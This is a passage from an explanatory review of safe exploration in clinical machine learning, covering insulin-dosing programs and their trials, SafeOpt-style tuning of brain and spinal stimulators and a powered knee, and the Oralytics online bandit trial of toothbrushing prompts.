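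Unlike the heparin program's filter, the third part discourages strange doses without forbidding them. The only fixed limit Wang and colleagues describe is a very wide range, 1 to 40 units. In a later trial at some of the same hospitals, patients treated by senior doctors received a median of about 30 units in a whole day.

The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L, and by 2.3 on a separate set of patients. The target range runs from 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, so the typical error is about a third of the range's width. A patient with a predicted glucose of 5.5 could easily have a real value of 3.4, which is too low. The reward has the same flaw as the heparin one, because it scores every value below 3.9 as −1, whether the low is mild or life-threatening.

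### Doses that doctors rarely gave

Before trying such a policy on patients, researchers want to know how well it would do. Records show what happened under the doctors' policy, not under the new one. A common solution is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have done. Wang and colleagues used a version of this method. For each decision, it calculates the ratio

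ρ = (probability that the program gives this dose) / (probability that the doctors gave it)

and multiplies the ratios for all of a patient's decisions to get that patient's weight.

Suppose a program always picks one particular dose in each situation, and doctors picked the same dose half the time. Each matching decision has a ratio of 2, and any mismatch makes the patient's weight zero. Over seven decisions, only one patient in 128 matches throughout. In a data set the size of Wang and colleagues', that leaves about 100 patients, each with a weight of 128. If doctors gave one of the seven doses only 2% of the time, the number of matching patients would drop to about four. The policy would then look dangerous if one of the four did badly for an unrelated reason, or excellent if all four were lucky.

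Importance sampling therefore works worst where a new policy departs from ordinary care. A patient model doesn't avoid the problem, because it learned from the same patients.

The best-known medical policy learned from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It used intensive-care data to learn how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A central objection from critics was that where its recommendations differed from what doctors usually did, the records contained too few similar patients to show whether its choices were better.

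Records can also mislead when doctors act on information the program lacks. In an invented example, a drug cuts the death rate of very ill patients from 50% to 40%. Doctors give it to all of these patients and to none of the milder cases, of whom 10% die. The records therefore show a death rate of 40% with the drug and 10% without it. A program that couldn't tell how ill the patients were would estimate that the drug quadruples the risk of death. More records of the same kind would increase its confidence in this wrong estimate. Doctors could make the comparison fair by giving the drug to some patients at random, but that would be exploration on real patients.

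Wang and colleagues also report that patients whose actual doses were close to the program's recommendations had better glucose control. This is weaker support for the program than it seems, because the program had learned partly by imitating doctors and so tended to recommend typical doses. Patients who are easy to treat probably get typical doses too, and they would do well with or without the program.

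In another test, three specialists agreed on doses for 40 patients. RL-DITR's doses differed from theirs by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. This is useful evidence that the program wouldn't recommend absurd doses. But the test counted any difference from the specialists' doses as an error, so a program that had found better doses would have scored worse than one that matched theirs.

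### Sixteen patients in Shanghai

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried RL-DITR on 16 hospital patients for up to five days each. The program recommended doses, which doctors checked twice a day and could reject. The doctors accepted 90.2% of them.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose from finger-prick tests | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
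| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had a severe low, which the trial defined as a reading under 2.2 mmol/L or an episode in which the patient needed help. Patients spent about 17 minutes below 3.9 mmol/L on the first day and 19 on the last, so average glucose fell without noticeably more low readings.

The trial had no comparison group, and its patients were in hospital so that doctors could get their glucose under control. To work out how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues assumed that ordinary treatment by doctors would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting point of 11. Average glucose in the trial fell by the same amount. The program may have done as well as doctors usually do, but the result is not evidence that it did better.

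The trial tested the program together with the doctors' veto, so it also gives limited evidence about the program's own safety. If the 9.8% of recommendations that doctors rejected included the most dangerous ones, the program would have done worse alone.

### The larger trial tested a different program

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a system called iNCDSS in a comparison involving 149 adults at three hospitals. iNCDSS is separate from RL-DITR, though both come from the same Shanghai hospital and their research teams overlap.

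However, Ying and colleagues trace iNCDSS to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), who built it with XGBoost and described it in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. XGBoost combines many small decision trees to predict a number, in this case an insulin dose. It learns from examples rather than rewards, so it is not reinforcement learning. The trial of RL-DITR also has its own registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, titled *Insulin Titration System Based on Deep Learning*. The randomised trial is good evidence that doctors can work safely with a program trained on records, but it doesn't test whether learning from rewards adds anything.

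Half of the patients received doses computed by iNCDSS, and a doctor reviewed those doses each morning. For the other half, specialists with more than ten years of experience chose the doses. Each patient took part for five days and wore a glucose sensor, but neither the doctors nor the program used its readings for dosing.

| Measure | iNCDSS | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 76.4% | 73.6% |
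| Time between 3.0 and 3.9 mmol/L | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Median time below 3.0 mmol/L | 0% | 0% |
| Patients with a severe low (under 2.2 mmol/L) | 0 | 0 |

The trial was a *non-inferiority* test, so the researchers decided in advance how much worse than the doctors the program could be and still pass. They set the limit at six percentage points of time in the target range. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the program's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. The program passed because even the worst value in the interval was within the limit, but the trial did not show that it was better than the doctors.

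The safety evidence is stronger than for RL-DITR but still limited. None of the 75 patients had a severe glucose low, but the true risk could still be as high as 3.9% over a similar stay. The trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, serious infections or planned surgery. Their glucose is harder to control, and a dosing error could harm them more.

Doctors accepted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all of the doses were good or busy doctors had stopped checking them closely. In earlier work on RL-DITR, doctors had become more willing to accept its doses after a few weeks of using it.

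A veto protects patients only if doctors can recognise a bad recommendation. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tried to help them do this by showing which facts about the patient had influenced each recommended dose. With these explanations, junior clinicians chose more accurate doses, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups felt more confident, which could make the senior clinicians less likely to question a wrong dose even though they had become little more accurate.

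### Changing the dose without changing the policy

Newer work covers more kinds of patients and methods. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, which ran the earlier trials, has registered another, *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* (listed by Tundra Space). The hospital plans to randomise 140 patients outside the specialist diabetes wards to insulin doses set by a program or by doctors. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) set out to develop a system based on a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different methods, including some that adapt to the patient.

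The iNCDSS program recalculated each patient's dose every day from the latest readings, and the propofol program changed the pump rate every five seconds. Both adapted to the patient without learning online, because the rule for choosing the dose stayed the same. Wang and colleagues likewise used a single version of RL-DITR, version 1.0, in all their clinical tests.

Researchers could retrain these programs on the results of their trials, but the new records would cover much the same doses as the old ones, because the programs had learned from doctors' past decisions and doctors removed some of the recommendations they disliked. Learning about doses that doctors rarely give would still take deliberate exploration.

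## Brain stimulators and powered prostheses tuned on the person wearing them

Exploring on patients is easier with an electrical implant than with insulin, because researchers can try a setting for half a minute and then change it, while an insulin dose works for hours. In *deep brain stimulation*, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and essential tremor, a pulse generator sends current through a thin wire to a spot deep in the brain. The right current reduces shaking, but too much, or current in the wrong place, can cause tingling, muscle contractions or trouble speaking. Clinicians find good settings by trial and error, often over several visits. Spinal stimulators and powered artificial knees need similar tuning for each person.

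The programs that tuned stimulators in these studies use *Bayesian optimisation*. The program uses the results so far to estimate how good each setting would be and how uncertain that estimate is, then uses both to choose the next test. This method is closely related to reinforcement learning. As in a bandit problem, the program assumes that one test doesn't affect the next, and it looks for a single best setting rather than a policy. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* explains that the method suits physical systems because it can find good settings after a few trials, while reinforcement learning often needs far more data.

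### How SafeOpt widens the safe set

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation will test a painful setting if the setting might turn out to be the best. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed an algorithm called SafeOpt to prevent this. Their version used one score for both benefit and safety, but later versions estimate the two separately, as in these steps:

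1. Clinicians supply at least one setting that they know is safe.
2. The program estimates the benefit and the side effects of the other settings. Each estimate has an error band, which is narrow near tested settings and wide far from them.
3. The program counts a setting as safe only if its worst plausible side effects are within the limit. To judge untested settings, it assumes a maximum rate at which side effects can rise.
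4. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might show further settings to be safe. It tests the one with the widest error band.
5. It adds the result to its data and returns to step 2.

In this invented example, the limit on a side-effect score is 5, and the score at 1.0 mA is 2. If the score can rise by at most 2 per mA, the highest safe current is

1.0 + (5 − 2) / 2 = 2.5 mA

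The program tests 2.5 mA, and the score there is 4. This is one point from the limit, so the safe range grows by another 0.5 mA, to 3.0 mA.

If the researchers had assumed a maximum rise of 1 point per mA, the first reading would have allowed 4.0 mA immediately. The second reading contradicts this assumption, because the score rose by 2 points over 1.5 mA, or about 1.33 per mA. At that rate, the score at 4.0 mA would be 6, so a program that went straight to 4.0 mA would have revealed the mistake only by breaking the limit.

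Assuming too steep a rise is safe but slow. If the score actually rises by 1.33 per mA, it reaches the limit at 3.25 mA. With an assumed maximum of 2 per mA, the program needs two readings before it can test 3.0 mA. With an assumed maximum of 4 per mA, it needs six. Measurement error slows it further. If each reading could be wrong by 0.5, the worst-case score at 1.0 mA is 2.5, and even with the assumed maximum of 2 per mA, the first step can go only to 2.25 mA. Sui and colleagues also note that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably.

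They prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and finds a nearly optimal one among those it can reach from the starting point. Like the method of Vignola and colleagues, SafeOpt may never reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region. The proof also depends on a correct maximum rate, which is hard to know for a new patient. A common variant drops the maximum rate and uses only the error bands, which tends to widen the safe set more aggressively.

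Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt in a simulation that used previously recorded responses to 351 spinal stimulations of injured rats. An unrestricted algorithm soon chose settings that broke the safety limit, while SafeOpt safely explored much of the range it could reach.

### Fifteen patients with tremor

Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, tested a related program on nine people with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. Clinicians had already found good settings for all of them. The researchers switched each stimulator off, waited ten minutes and let the program search for settings from scratch. The program could choose among four contacts on the wire and change the voltage in steps of 0.2 V.

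After each change, the program waited ten seconds. The patient then did two ten-second movement tests while wearing a smartwatch that measured the tremor, and rated side effects as none, mild, moderate or severe. The program added a penalty to the tremor score of 1 for mild side effects, 4 for moderate and 5 for severe. The tremor score runs from 0 to 4, so no improvement in tremor could make up for a moderate side effect.

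In the first phase, a clinician set a maximum voltage for each contact before the search began. In the second phase, the program found the limits itself, using the variant of SafeOpt that relies on error bands alone. It started at 1 V on each contact and could never exceed 5 V. Because this variant can widen the safe set quickly, the researchers also limited each increase. During the first round of tests, the maximum voltage for a contact could rise by 1 V if the patient had reported no side effect there, by 0.5 V after a mild one, and not at all after a moderate or severe one. The system could also be shut off quickly.

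In both phases, the program's best settings reduced tremor about as much as the clinicians' settings had. Two patients took part in both.

| | Clinician set the limits | Program found the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 7 |
| Average settings tested in the first round | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Average settings tested in both rounds | 21.0 | 30.1 |
| Patients who preferred the program's setting | 2 | 3 |
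| Patients with no preference | 5 | 3 |
| Patients who preferred the clinician's setting | 3 | 1 |

In the first round, the program needed 17% more tests when it had to find the limits itself. This is only a rough measure of the extra testing the safety constraint required, because most of the patients differed between the two phases and the second phase used a more efficient rule for choosing tests. The first phase's count also leaves out the clinician's work in setting the limits. An earlier program that tried every contact at 1 V intervals needed 25.2 tests on average, again in different patients.

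The second round was for patients who needed a more complicated pattern of current. Six of the seven patients in the second phase had this round, compared with four of the ten in the first, which explains much of the gap between 21.0 and 30.1 settings. Even so, testing 30 settings for half a minute each takes only about 15 minutes, plus the time to report side effects.

Sarikhani and colleagues conclude that the system is safe, but they give no tally of side effects and do not say whether anyone used the shut-off. Even if none of the seven patients in the second phase had a severe side effect, the true risk could be as high as 35% per patient. The evidence of benefit also has gaps, since patients and examiners knew which setting was on during the final comparison. Four patients had worse tremor on the program's setting than on the clinician's, two of them probably because they had more tremor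 when writing or drawing, tasks the program had not tested. More exploration with the same movement tests would not have solved that problem.

*SAFE-OPT* (2024) describes a program that looked for the strongest stimulation a rat could receive without doing worse on a memory task. The program needed about as many tests as ordinary, unrestricted Bayesian optimisation and never exceeded the animal's safety threshold.

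In simulations reported in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, standard Bayesian optimisation tested the edges of the permitted range too often when stimulation had only a small benefit, as is common in neurology and psychiatry. An unrestricted search could therefore be dangerous in people, because slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure.

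### Spinal implants with far more settings

Spinal stimulation can help some paralysed people move again, but the implants have many contacts, and clinicians must choose which ones carry current and in which direction. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, a version of SafeOpt for such problems. StageOpt first widens the safe set as far as it can and only then looks for the most beneficial setting, so clinicians can ask only about comfort in the first stage, without measuring benefit.

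Researchers tried StageOpt on one patient paralysed in all four limbs, who practised gripping while the program chose stimulation patterns for a 32-channel implant. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it chose no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found all the safe patterns after 300 to 400 trials, or five to seven weeks if the trials were evenly spaced. Its patterns clearly beat the physician's best choice only after about 400 trials.

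The patient waited weeks for a better setting, partly because StageOpt starts searching for the most beneficial settings only after it has finished widening the safe set. Nobody ran an unrestricted program on the same patient, so the length of the delay this caused is unknown. Some of the later improvement may also have come from practice. StageOpt assumes that the patient's response to each pattern stays the same, which is doubtful over ten weeks of rehabilitation.

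Caution slows learning more in spinal stimulation than in deep brain stimulation because there are far more possible settings. Sarikhani and colleagues' deep brain stimulation program had about 100 combinations of contact and voltage to choose from in its first round. The spinal implant in *High-dimensional Optimistic Safe Optimization with Projection to Distance-preserving, Quasi-physical Spaces* (Yi, Wei and colleagues, 2022) allowed more than 10¹⁵ electrode patterns, before counting different strengths and frequencies of current. SafeOpt normally works through a grid of possible settings, which *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler and colleagues, 2024) identifies as an obstacle when there are many settings.

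Yi and colleagues loosened the safety constraint to speed up learning. SafeOpt allows a setting only if the worst end of its error band meets the side-effect limit, while their program requires only the best end to meet it. Suppose the limit is 5 and the estimate for an untested setting is 5.5, give or take 1. SafeOpt rules out the setting because the score could be 6.5, but the looser rule allows it because the score could be 4.5. If the band extends one standard deviation on each side, the looser rule can allow a setting with only a 16% estimated chance of meeting the limit.

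In simulations, this program found much better settings than SafeOpt and did about as well as an unrestricted program, with far fewer unsafe choices. Yi and colleagues then used it on a patient who could not move their legs voluntarily. They used the patient's pain ratings as the safety measure, and clinicians could reject a stimulation pattern before trying it. The program's best pattern was about 10% better than a human expert's at activating one hip muscle without the others. Yi and colleagues do not report how many unsafe patterns the patient experienced.

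They defend the looser limit on the grounds that a minority of patterns cause mild, short-term side effects, such as pain or flatulence, and that each test takes enough effort to make a slow search burdensome. This seems reasonable for a patient who can report pain immediately and has agreed to the trade-off. It would not justify the same limit for a brain implant that might cause a seizure.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) shows how brief these tests can be. The researchers first recorded one patient's muscle responses in 132 trials, using stimulation patterns common in therapy. In the next 504 trials, the program chose 441 of the patterns and a therapist chose the rest. Each of the program's patterns ran for 0.8 seconds, so all 441 totaled less than six minutes. Therapists supervised every trial, and the program could use only numbers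 of electrodes that matched clinical experience.

### A powered knee that adjusts to its wearer

A powered knee has a motor that helps bend and straighten the leg, and its settings have to suit the wearer's body and way of walking. Prosthetists usually adjust them by hand while watching the person walk. Wen, Si, Huang and colleagues developed reinforcement learning methods for this task. These methods count as reinforcement learning because they learn a policy for changing the settings based on how the knee is moving, and each change affects the movement on which the next change is based.

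*Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2020) introduced PICE, an algorithm to reduce the time needed to tune a prosthesis to its wearer. It can learn from recorded data, from the current wearer or from both. In treadmill tests, PICE tuned 12 settings within 45 adjustments. In *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) used online learning to make the robotic knee copy the motion of the wearer's other knee, instead of a target chosen by researchers. They tested this in simulation and on two able-bodied people.

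Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, moved PICE from the treadmill to a five-metre walkway and a knee already on the market. Three men without amputations wore the knee on an adapter, with an overhead harness to catch them if they fell. The program adjusted four settings that prosthetists already use, such as how far the knee bends as the leg swings forward. Every six strides, it compared four knee angles with their targets and received this reward:

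reward = −(sum of squared errors + 0.3 × sum of squared adjustments)

An error of 1 equals half the width of the angle's permitted range. For the maximum bend during the swing, that half-width is 20 degrees. Suppose the program changes one setting by 0.15 and the maximum bend then falls 10 degrees short of its target, with the other angles on target. The error is 0.5, and the reward is −(0.25 + 0.007), or about −0.257.

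The penalty for large adjustments is therefore tiny, and adjustments stayed small mainly because of a separate limit. Each setting ran from 0 to 1, and the program could change it by at most 0.15 at a time, so crossing the whole range took at least seven adjustments, or 42 strides. The target angles also had to lie within ranges that the researchers considered safe for walking. The researchers set these limits in advance, as Sarikhani and colleagues did with their voltages, and neither team cites an accident as the reason.

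Each run started from random settings. It ended in success when the knee had been close to its targets after at least four of the last five adjustments, so each count below includes some adjustments that served to confirm success. The second man also tried a target with less bend in the knee.

| Run | Adjustments | Walking time | Stumble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 8 | 1.7 minutes | None reported |
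| Second man, first target | 10 | 2.3 minutes | At adjustment 2 |
| Second man, less bend | 8 | 1.7 minutes | At adjustment 3 |
| Third man | 18 | 4.2 minutes | None reported |

On average, the errors in the four angles fell by 64% to 90%. Nobody fell or needed the harness. After each stumble, the knee's motion recovered within one further adjustment, and the program reached its target without restarting. But both stumbles happened within the limits, so the limits did not guarantee steady walking. The same stumble could be more serious for someone with an amputation and no harness.

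Most of the exploration had taken place earlier, on a fourth man. He walked 900 strides on a treadmill while the program made 150 random adjustments within the same limits, one every six strides. PICE learned its starting policy from his data. Liu and colleagues do not report how often he stumbled, although he faced far more random changes than the others.

The program was set to update its policy after every 12 adjustments, but only the third man walked long enough to trigger an update. In the other three runs the policy stayed fixed, although the knee's settings kept changing. The update reduced the error in the program's predictions by 47%, but that figure comes from only six adjustments. The study is better evidence that a policy can transfer between people than that online learning helps, though all four men may have walked in similar ways. Nobody tested whether reaching the target angles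 improved their walking or comfort.

### Why quick feedback allows more exploration

A tremor patient can try 18 stimulator settings in about nine minutes, at half a minute each. Trying 18 doses of heparin, with a wait of four to six hours for each blood test, would take three to four and a half days, and one dose could still be affecting the blood when doctors gave the next. The stimulator program receives the result of each setting before it selects another, so one bad setting doesn't have to lead to several more.

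A clinician can also switch off the current or restore the knee's old settings, but cannot take back an injection. This limits the harm from a wrong choice when the effect is tingling or a brief cramp, and small steps give the patient a chance to report a mild side effect before it becomes severe. Being able to stop helps much less with a seizure or a fall, which can injure someone before anyone reacts.

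Some effects of stimulation appear too slowly for short tests to detect. Sarikhani and colleagues waited ten minutes for the old stimulation to wear off and allowed five minutes before each final examination, but they waited only ten seconds between settings during the search. The program could have missed benefits or side effects that took a few minutes to appear.

The delay depends on the illness as well as the device. Doctors who use deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders usually wait weeks between changes and rely on patients' own reports, according to Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*. The paper uses simulations to develop a faster approach, in which an objective measure of brain function would let doctors test a setting in seconds or minutes. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized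 cognitive control enhancement* later tried this in six rats. The program changed the current after each trial of a task and found a level that shortened every animal's reaction time. A faster reaction does not by itself show recovery from a mental illness, so a program that learns from reaction time could quickly settle on a setting that does not help the patient.

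## Phone prompts: trials in which the algorithm did explore on patients

People can ignore a phone message, so researchers have let learning programs experiment much more freely with messages than with drugs. The best-documented case is Oralytics, an app and a connected toothbrush for people at risk of dental disease. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, a program decided whether to send each patient a prompt about brushing. The program learned online, updating its policy every week from the patients' results.

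### One decision

The program made its choices for the day at about four in the morning. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list what it took into account for each person:

- whether the decision was for the morning or the evening
- how well the person had brushed over the past week
- how many prompts the person had received over the past week
- whether the person had opened the app the day before

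The score for one brushing session was the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, with a maximum of 180.

A linear model used these facts to predict the reward with a prompt and without one. The difference between the two predictions is the *advantage* of sending the prompt. The program could only estimate the advantage, so it worked with a range of plausible values. Suppose three values are equally likely: −5, 2 and 10 seconds of good brushing. Two of the three are above zero, so ordinary Thompson sampling would send the prompt with a probability of 67%.

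Oralytics used a smoothed version. It converted each plausible advantage x into a probability and then took the average:

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 3e^(−0.515x))

The three values gave 21%, 49% and 79%, so the chance of a prompt was about 50%. The program then made a random draw to decide whether to send the person one.

Ordinary Thompson sampling treats an advantage of a tenth of a second the same as one of ten seconds. When prompts make almost no difference, small accidents in the data can therefore push the probability a long way up or down, and a repeat of the trial could treat the same people quite differently. With the smoothed version, the chance of a prompt settles near 35% when the advantage is close to zero. (The design paper gives 30% for this case, but its published settings work out at 35%.)

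### The Sunday update

Every Sunday morning the program re-estimated its model from everyone's results so far. The reward was the brushing score minus a penalty for sending too many prompts. One penalty applied if a person already averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing and had recently received prompts at more than half of the decisions. A second applied to anyone who had recently received prompts at more than 80% of the decisions. If each penalty is 100 seconds, the value the designers used in their first simulations, then someone who averages 120 seconds, has been getting prompts 60% of the time, and brushes well for 130 seconds after another prompt earns a reward of 30.

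Oralytics included the penalty because its algorithm was a bandit, which ignores how today's prompt affects next week's behaviour. The designers knew that too many prompts could make people stop paying attention. They considered a full model of how people change over time but judged that 140 noisy decisions per person were too few to fit one.

Because data were scarce, they also *pooled* the results and used one model for all the participants. A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the program has to learn only the average advantage of a prompt, and its initial estimate is zero. With the trial's settings for noise and initial uncertainty, and a 35% chance of a prompt, a week of results from one person suggesting that a prompt adds 10 seconds would raise the estimate to only 1.9 seconds. The same result from 20 people would raise it to 8.3 seconds.

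Pooling has a drawback when people differ, because the program learns what works for the average participant. Trella and colleagues checked this afterwards by simulating the trial with models fitted to each participant. The pooled program reached an average score of 69.7 seconds, against 69.4 for a program that learned separately for each person. The difference is too small to matter for dental health, but pooling did not lower the average score in the simulation.

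The first participants had to wait before the program's learning could help them. Until 15 people had started, which the designers expected to take about five weeks, the program chose prompts using only initial estimates from a nine-person pilot study.

### A floor under exploration

The formula above keeps the probability of sending a prompt between 20% and 80%, a limit researchers call *clipping*. However strong the evidence was that prompts worked or didn't work in some situation, the program still had to send one at least a fifth of the time and withhold one at least a fifth of the time. Over 140 decisions, each person would on average get at least 28 prompts and go without at least 28 times.

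Safety constraints in robotics or drug dosing stop a learner from taking certain actions. Clipping stops it from giving any action up. Like the minimum probability that Kanrar and colleagues gave every dose, it lets researchers measure an action's effect after the trial. Suppose the program had been free to send prompts 99% of the time. Each person would then have had only one or two decisions without a prompt, the same shortage of controls that spoiled the Michigan ECMO trial. The number of decisions needed for a given precision is proportional to

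1 / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the chance of a prompt. Compared with an even split, a trial needs about 1.6 times as many decisions at 80% and 25 times as many at 99%.

Participants get worse prompting so that the trial can collect this information. If a prompt adds five seconds of good brushing in some situation, withholding it a fifth of the time loses an average of one second per decision. Where prompts do nothing, the participant gets about two pointless messages every five days. These harms are small, but in a dosing trial a 20% floor would mean giving at least one patient in five a dose known to be bad.

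The choice of bounds is a judgement. The team's earlier simulations, in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), used 10% and 90%. *reBandit* (2024) describes the algorithm for MiWaves, a trial of phone messages to reduce cannabis use. MiWaves used the same bounds as Oralytics, 20% and 80%.

Simulations before the trial estimated the effect of two of the other restrictions. Updating weekly instead of daily lowered the average brushing score by at most about 0.2 seconds in twelve simulated settings, and in some of them the weekly version did better. Using the smooth curve instead of a version ten times steeper lowered the score by at most about 0.3 seconds. Both differences are within the noise of the simulations. Trella and colleagues used the same clipping bounds in every version they compared, so they did not measure the effect of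 clipping.

### Fixing the learning rule in advance

The anaesthesia researchers fixed their policy before the first volunteer arrived. The Oralytics team let its policy change every week, but used an update procedure set before the trial. That procedure specified which facts the program would use, the reward, the starting assumptions, the bounds and the day of the update.

Their reason was the rules for publicly funded research. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design before it starts. Trella and colleagues take this requirement to cover any learning algorithm that is part of the treatment. They wanted to avoid improvised changes because, if engineers had adjusted the algorithm whenever its choices looked poor, other scientists could not have known exactly which treatment the trial had tested. They don't cite any accident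 as a reason for these restrictions.

A fixed procedure also makes the decisions reproducible. The program saved each probability it used, the data behind each update and the seeds of its random draws, so researchers can rerun it and get the same prompts. The anaesthesia team could test the exact policy it would use on volunteers, whereas the Oralytics team could test only the procedure, in simulation, because nobody knew which policies it would produce.

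### When the software failed

When nobody may adjust the program during a trial, the researchers need a plan for faults. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, sorted possible faults into three levels. Red faults harm participants' experience or ruin the data, for example by sending someone far too many prompts. Yellow faults stop the program from learning or personalising. Green faults do no further damage if someone records them for the later analysis. Red and yellow faults triggered an automatic email to the engineers.

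The team also prepared *fallbacks*, backup procedures that start automatically. Each morning the program sent the phone a schedule for the next 70 days. The first day used up-to-date information, the rest of the first two weeks used a best guess, and all later decisions had a 50% chance of a prompt. If the system went down or the person didn't open the app, the phone followed the last schedule it had received. If the program couldn't make a proper schedule, it used a 50% chance for every decision. Because the researchers knew that probability, they could still use those days to estimate the effect of prompts.

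The trial used all of the fallbacks:

| Fault | Days | People affected each day | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | Phones followed the last saved schedule |
| The program could not read its database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | 50% chance of a prompt |
| Data on app use did not arrive | 8 | 1 | The update left out the affected data |

Together, these faults affected about 2% of participants' days in the trial. One arose as more people joined, because the program requested data from another part of the system too often and began to get empty replies.

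The more damaging faults were outside the learning program. At one point staff noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. The software that passed schedules to the phones had stopped waiting before the program finished and sent some people blank schedules. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. Another error saved seven participants' data incorrectly, so Trella and colleagues could analyse only 72 of the 79 participants, a loss of 9%, which is far more than the faults in the table caused.

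MiWaves, which enrolled 122 people aged 18 to 25 for 30 days each in the spring of 2024, also had software trouble. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) report in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* that the monitoring systems in the two trials caught computers running out of memory, database timeouts and failed connections. Most of these failures could also have occurred in a program with a fixed policy, but they are more serious for an online learner because bad data can also distort its later decisions.

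### Whether the program learned anything

A learning program's estimates always drift as data come in, so a rising curve doesn't prove that the program has learned. Trella and colleagues used *re-sampling* to check whether chance could explain the changes. For each of 16 situations, they built a simulated version of the trial in which prompts had no effect in that situation. They ran the program through each version 500 times and compared its estimates with those from the real trial. If the real estimates differed greatly from the simulated ones, chance was an unlikely explanation.

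They highlight three of the situations:

| Time | Recent brushing score | Recent prompts | Opened app the day before | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% of decisions | No | Prompts help, and the evidence looks real |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% of decisions | Yes | Prompts don't help, and the evidence looks real |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% of decisions | No | Prompts seemed to help, but probably by chance |

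The first two make sense, because a person who brushes badly and has had few reminders has the most to gain from one. The third is a useful warning, because without the re-sampling the team could have reported a plausible success. But with sixteen comparisons, a few convincing curves could appear by chance, so they are modest evidence.

Learning where prompts help also does not necessarily improve people's brushing. Everyone in the trial had the same learning program, so there was no comparison group with a fixed policy or no prompts. Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of the effect on brushing to separate work.

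*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program sent prompts at 34% of decisions, almost exactly the rate the formula gives when the advantage is zero. The program may have sent prompts often in some situations and rarely in others, but the average gives no sign that it found them widely useful.

### Earlier trials with phone messages

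Before Oralytics, Yom-Tov and colleagues reported a similar experiment in 2017 with 27 inactive people who had type 2 diabetes. A program sent them text messages to encourage walking and learned from their phones' step counts which messages worked. People who got these messages became more active and walked faster, and their blood glucose fell more than in the comparison group, who got reminders that did not adapt. This trial had the comparison that Oralytics lacked, but with so few people, one or two unusual patients could have produced much of the difference.

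HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, did not use a learning algorithm in its first trial. For six weeks, it sent 44 adults suggestions at random, with a fixed probability. Walking suggestions raised the number of steps in the next half hour by about a quarter on average, but the effect faded over the weeks. A later version used a form of Thompson sampling to decide five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Ghosh and colleagues developed the re-sampling test on data from that version to check whether the algorithm's apparent personalisation was real.

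A newer trial, REINFORCE, randomised 60 people with diabetes to receive either text messages chosen by reinforcement learning or no messages. Adherence to medication was about 14 percentage points higher in the group that received messages. This result supports the messages and the reinforcement learning together, but messages chosen without it might have worked as well.

### Prompts that arrived too late

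The Oralytics team later found that prompts often arrived after people had already brushed, which was a larger obstacle to learning than any of the team's restrictions. Prompt times depended on when people said they usually brushed and stayed fixed for the whole trial. Gullapalli and colleagues found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days when a person both received a prompt and brushed, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived.

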